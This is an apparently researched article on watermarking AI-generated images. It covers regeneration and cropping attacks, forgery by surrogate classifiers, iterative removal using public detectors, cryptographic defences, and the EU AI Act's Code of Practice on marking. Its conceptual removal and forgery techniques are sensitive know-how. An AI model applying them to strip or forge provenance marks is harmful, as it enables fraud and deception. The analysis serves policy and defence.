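Francati and colleagues mainly measured whether the decoder could recover the hidden codeword, and Gunn and colleagues had already described the decoder as less robust than the detector. The surplus formula suggests, however, that the detector would fail too. In the example that Francati and colleagues analyse most closely, 48% of the signs were wrong, which leaves a surplus of less than 0.01%. The real detector gives more weight to the more reliable signs, but that is unlikely to be enough for it to detect the watermark.

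The edit probably displaces the watermark more than it destroys it. Each part of the picture shifts slightly, so the detector checks for each sign in the wrong position. A detector that tried many crops and sizes might recover some marks, but it would take longer and need a stricter threshold to avoid extra false alarms. Tree-Ring is more robust to cropping because its key is a regular pattern, but that regularity also lets an observer with many images detect the watermark. Robustness to cropping and undetectability may therefore be hard to combine.

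Francati and colleagues also prove a limit for watermarks based on codes. If an attacker replaces every bit with a random one, about half the bits change, and the detector must reject the resulting random string to avoid false positives. No such watermark can therefore survive independent changes to more than half of its bits. For symbols with q possible values, the limit is a share of 1 − 1/q, and Francati and colleagues construct codes that tolerate any smaller share. As they acknowledge, cropping does not change signs independently, so the theorem doesn't explain why their edit works.

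### Proposals from 2026

An undetectable watermark can still be removed. Someone who makes an image with a service that watermarks every image already knows the watermark is there. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) discusses earlier work showing that such a person can exploit the way Gunn and colleagues' scheme uses signs. A targeted change then removes the watermark more efficiently than random noise of the same size.

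The earlier work also offered a defence, which applies a secret rotation to the starting noise so that an attacker does not know which changes matter. Its designers proved that an attacker without access to the detector can do no better than add random noise. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can submit large batches of images to the detector could work out the rotation. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 this would take on the order of 270 million queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, which they concede is prohibitive. Still, detector access is becoming more common, and Google already lets the public check images for SynthID. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) likewise argues that the underlying code must withstand attackers who can query its decoder.

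Lee and Chang's own scheme combines the permanent secret rotation with a new one for each image. They prove that an efficient attacker with batch access to the detector gains almost nothing over someone who adds random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's change. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker may be able to identify half of the dimensions and concentrate the whole change there, but cannot tell which directions within that half matter. They also report that the scheme withstands regeneration, JPEG compression and the targeted attack on signs.

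This guarantee is stronger than the one Gunn and colleagues offer, but it depends on how much the attacker changes the starting noise, not the picture. An edit that a viewer would hardly notice can make an enormous change to the starting noise, as the cropping result shows. The theorem gives no assurance against such an edit, because random noise of the same size might also remove the watermark.

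*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a way to prove authorship without a hidden signal. The picture's author feeds a public identity, the prompt, the model settings and some random bits into a cryptographic hash function, and the output determines the starting noise. To claim the picture later, the author reveals these inputs. An adjudicator uses them to regenerate the original and measures how closely the disputed picture resembles it. The adjudicator also generates other pictures from the same prompt to estimate how often a match this close would occur by chance.

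Regeneration has no separate signal to erase here, because the evidence is the picture itself. To defeat the claim, an attacker must make the picture less like the original. Lee and colleagues report chance-match probabilities as low as 2⁻⁵⁰ after compression, noise and regeneration. The adjudicator needs only about 8,300 sample pictures to estimate such a probability, far too few to observe an event that rare. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly matches become rarer as they get closer, which Lee and colleagues support with theory and with measurements on Stable Diffusion.

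The method suits an artist who wants credit for a generated picture, but it doesn't help a platform that finds an unfamiliar image and has no author's record to compare it with. Cropping and rotation are also still a problem, because the author has to supply the transformation that aligns the two pictures and a judge has to accept it as reasonable. Lee and colleagues say similarity measures that can handle such changes are an open area of research.

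## What the result means for rules on marking AI-generated images

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after Xuandong Zhao posted the first version of the regeneration paper, seven AI companies promised the US government that they would develop "robust technical mechanisms", for example watermarking, to let people know when AI has produced what they see or hear (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden administration expected these mechanisms to reduce fraud and deception while leaving people free to create with AI.

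According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), the companies also pledged in a companion document to work towards a technical framework that would help people distinguish users' own pictures and recordings from AI-generated ones. To do this, people have to draw conclusions from the absence of a mark on an image, and regeneration makes those conclusions much less reliable.

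### What a missing watermark shows

When a detector finds no watermark in an image, the image may have come from a camera or from a generator that adds no watermark. Someone may also have removed the watermark, or the viewer may have used the wrong detector. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues point out that without a common standard, each company can identify only the output of its own systems. They add that open models are hard to cover because people who run a model themselves can change how it generates.

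A missing watermark is still some evidence that an image is not AI-generated. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 500 are AI-generated, and AI services have marked 400 of those. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 380 of the marked images and about 6 of the other 600. Of the 614 images it does not flag, 119 are AI-generated. A missing watermark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated from 50% to about 19%.

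If someone regenerates all 400 marked images and the detection rate drops to 7%, the ceiling in the main example that Zhao and colleagues plot, an unflagged image has about a 49% chance of being AI-generated. The viewer then learns almost nothing from the detector. A missing watermark is informative about pictures that nobody had a reason to tamper with, which excludes faked news photographs.

### Watermarks that people leave alone

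Zhao and colleagues argue in the survey that even a fragile watermark can be useful, because most users probably won't try to remove it. Their best example is a company that collects images from the internet to train a new model and wants to leave out AI-generated ones, since models that train repeatedly on their own output get worse. The people who posted the AI-generated images lose nothing when the company skips their images, so they have no reason to remove the watermark.

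This argument offers much less support for the 2023 pledge, which was about fraud and deception, because a fraudster has an obvious reason to remove the watermark. The survey also includes no figures on what share of people remove watermarks, and that share could grow if someone packaged regeneration as a free app.

Zhao wrote the survey with 13 others, including Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang from the regeneration paper and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They call watermarking "not a silver bullet" but think it can play "a crucial role" in making AI safer and more trustworthy. Their view is consistent with the removal theorem, which limits what a detector can do against a determined attacker but has no bearing on how many people will attack. They also ask lawmakers to take account of what current watermarks can and cannot do.

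### When the detector finds a watermark

A positive result is much stronger evidence. In the made-up example, 381 of the 386 flagged images are AI-generated. But that calculation assumes nobody is trying to fool the detector. A low false positive rate applies to images that people made without regard to the secret key, and it doesn't protect against someone who tries to forge a watermark.

Regeneration doesn't forge watermarks, but other attacks do. In one that Zhao and colleagues describe, the forger collects marked and unmarked images and trains a network to tell them apart. The forger then makes small changes to an unmarked image until the network classifies it as marked. The real detector often classifies the changed image as marked too.

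A forger can also work without machine learning, by asking a service for a harmless picture, editing it slightly into something harmful, and blaming the service. A robust watermark is supposed to survive small edits, so the detector will still attribute the picture to the service. Robustness therefore conflicts with resistance to forgery, at least if a single test has to provide both.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using two tests on the same watermark. A tolerant test would check whether an image probably came from AI, and a strict one would accept only an exact, unedited output. The strict test suits cases where someone wants to blame a company for a picture. It is useless for finding AI images in general, because any edit makes it fail.

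With many existing schemes, a dishonest company could also take a picture that a person drew and construct a key under which the picture appears to carry the company's watermark. For some schemes, the company can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the key in advance.

A genuine watermark can also mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, the result may carry the same watermark as a picture made entirely by AI.

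### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

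Because the law requires only what is feasible, a company can probably comply by using a watermark that regeneration removes, provided that no feasible alternative works better. Whether one does is arguable, given the record of semantic watermarks. If the law instead required a watermark that no one could remove, the removal theorem would mean that no pixel-level scheme could comply.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The EU published the amendment granting this extra time on 24 July, nine days before the duty began, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission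 recommends it where feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* reports.

Most of the technical detail is in a separate document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Six independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's web page for the Code, enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to it, which gives companies a reason to sign. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the law, though.

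The Code turns the four adjectives in Article 50(2) into tests:

- Effectiveness means that ordinary people can get a detection result and understand it.
- Reliability is about accuracy on unaltered content. Companies must measure their detector's errors on varied samples, including content without their mark.
- Robustness is about whether detection still works after someone has altered the content, innocently or not.
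- Interoperability means that people can check content from different companies without having to know which one made it. Open standards for this exist only for signed metadata. For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared method, such as a public "signpost" in the image that indicates which detector to use.

None of these tests comes with a minimum detection rate. Until officials recognise common benchmarks, companies test against their own and report the results.

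### Why the Code asks for two layers

The Code's drafters concluded that, in most cases, no single technique can pass all four tests. Signatories must therefore mark images with at least two layers: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Freshfields notes that the first draft called for several layers without specifying them. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and some closed physical products also need only one layer. A company may use a single technique for images if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two layers.

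The tests apply to the layers together, so the Code doesn't require a watermark to be robust on its own. This answers the objection that a watermark alone can't satisfy a legal duty of robustness.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the image file. The provider writes down that AI generated the picture, and ideally which system and when, then signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of two projects whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and the *New York Times*. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code as encouraging C2PA records for publishers who want to add more detail.

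A valid signature is much harder to fake than a watermark, and the record can hold far more than a few dozen bits. But the record is separate from the pixels, so it can be lost without any attack, such as when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to a website that discards metadata.

A watermark is likely to survive as an image moves between platforms, but it holds little information, and its detector sometimes makes mistakes. Metadata holds more information but may not reach everyone who sees the image. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report by NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends considering using the two together.

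Using both a signed record and a watermark protects well against accidents, because different accidents destroy each one. The combination adds much less protection against regeneration. The attacker's generator produces a new file, which won't contain the signed record unless someone copies it over. The image then stays marked only if the watermark survives, and regeneration disrupts the watermark too.

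An optional third layer, fingerprinting, might withstand regeneration better. A provider stores a short description of each image it generates, which still matches after moderate changes, and compares suspicious images with these records. A regenerated image has to look like the original to be useful to an attacker, so its fingerprint may well match. The Code allows fingerprints only as a supplement. NIST noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied in depth how well such records work at scale or how they affect privacy. Fingerprinting also doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers.

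### What the Code requires on robustness and removal

The Code's measure on robustness treats ordinary handling and deliberate attacks differently. Signatories "will ensure" that their marks are robust to typical processing, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning. Cropping matters because trimming and enlarging an image defeated Gunn and colleagues' undetectable watermark.

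Signatories must ensure that someone assesses the marks' resilience to "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks". The measure's general aim, stated in its opening, is for marks to keep working under attack as far as feasible, but the specific commitment is to assess their resilience. Each company also chooses which attacks are plausible enough to test. A company whose tests showed that regeneration removed most of its watermarks might still comply if it reported this honestly and could argue that nothing better was feasible.

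One of the Code's measures of resilience is also poorly suited to regeneration. Companies are to check whether their tools can detect tampering with a mark. That works for a forged signature or a damaged record, but a successful regeneration leaves no mark for the detector to find, so it can't distinguish the image from an ordinary photograph. Companies are also to measure the usual error rates after attacks, which would reveal the problem.

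Signatories may not sell or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" the marks. This covers an app that advertises watermark removal, but it does not obviously cover Stable Diffusion, whose purpose is to make pictures, even though Zhao and colleagues used it unmodified to remove watermarks. Signatories must also prohibit customers from stripping metadata on purpose, but that rule doesn't mention watermarks. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough to comply with it.

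If an attacker regenerated a picture with a signatory's own image service, the new picture would carry that service's marks. The obvious way to avoid this is to run an open model at home, where no one enforces the marking.

The Code also does not push companies towards the semantic watermarks that Zhao and colleagues recommended. It accepts watermarks added to finished pictures, such as Google's SynthID, as well as those the model adds while generating. It encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, but mainly so that businesses using those models can comply more easily. Stable Signature, for example, is built into the generator but is not semantic, and the diffusion attack removed almost all of its marks.

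### Public detectors

A watermark is useful to the public only if people can check for it. The Code therefore requires signatories to offer a free detector. The detector must be open to everyone if the general public could see the content. Smaller companies may charge heavy users, but journalists, researchers and fact-checkers get unlimited free access.

A public detector also helps attackers, who no longer have to guess how much noise is enough. They can add a little, check the result and add more until the watermark is no longer detected, without damaging the image more than necessary. The Code requires detection results to indicate, where feasible, whether they rest on metadata or on a watermark, so attackers also learn which of the two is left.

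The Code encourages signatories to limit how many images one person may check. Such limits can stop attacks that need millions of queries, like the one Lee and Chang analyse, but they will do little against someone who needs five or ten to remove the watermark from one picture.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, similarly requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to release public detection tools that can read it, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues. China's 2022 rules on synthetic content, which the survey also describes, require noticeable labels on content that might confuse or mislead the public.

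Viewers can read a visible label without a detector, and the removal theorem doesn't apply to it. But anyone can see where the label is and crop it out or paint over it. The EU also uses visible labels, under a separate duty. People and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this to viewers, which works when they are willing to be honest.

### Whether officials relied on the proof

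At least one official document, from NIST, cites the August 2023 version of the regeneration paper and summarises the result. NIST describes the proof's main limit more carefully than that version does. It states that the proof applies only to schemes that keep pixel-level changes small, and notes that watermarks such as Tree-Ring may be more secure.

NIST's summary is still somewhat too strong. It describes the removal as reliable and the output as a reconstruction of the unmarked image, but the noise the theorem requires can ruin the picture.

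The European Code mentions regeneration attacks by name but does not cite Zhao and colleagues or any other study. Its drafters refer only to "scientific reports" to explain why one technique is not enough. Their conclusion fits the paper, but the Code gives no evidence that the paper influenced them. By 2026 regeneration was a standard test in watermarking research, so they could have learned of it from many sources.

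### Hidden marks and privacy

Zhao and colleagues also describe cases where a watermark that survives attacks would be harmful. An AI service could hide a customer's account number in every picture the customer makes. If the customer later posts one under a pseudonym, anyone with access to the detector could connect the pseudonym to the account. Organisations have already traced leaks in a similar way, by sending each employee a slightly different version of the same email. An undetectable watermark would make such tracing worse, because the person being traced could not find out that the mark was there.

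The Code protects the privacy of people who check images better than that of people who make them. A detection service must delete each uploaded image immediately and may not use it for unrelated purposes. Signatories who add extra details to the metadata should leave out privacy-sensitive information. The measure on watermarks has no such clause, although EU data protection law still applies. Under another measure, signatories are to include in the detection result any additional information the watermark holds, which would be dangerous if that information identified a person.

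Regeneration could protect a dissident who made a satirical picture with an AI service by removing a hidden account number before they post the picture. It would probably also remove the mark showing that AI made it.
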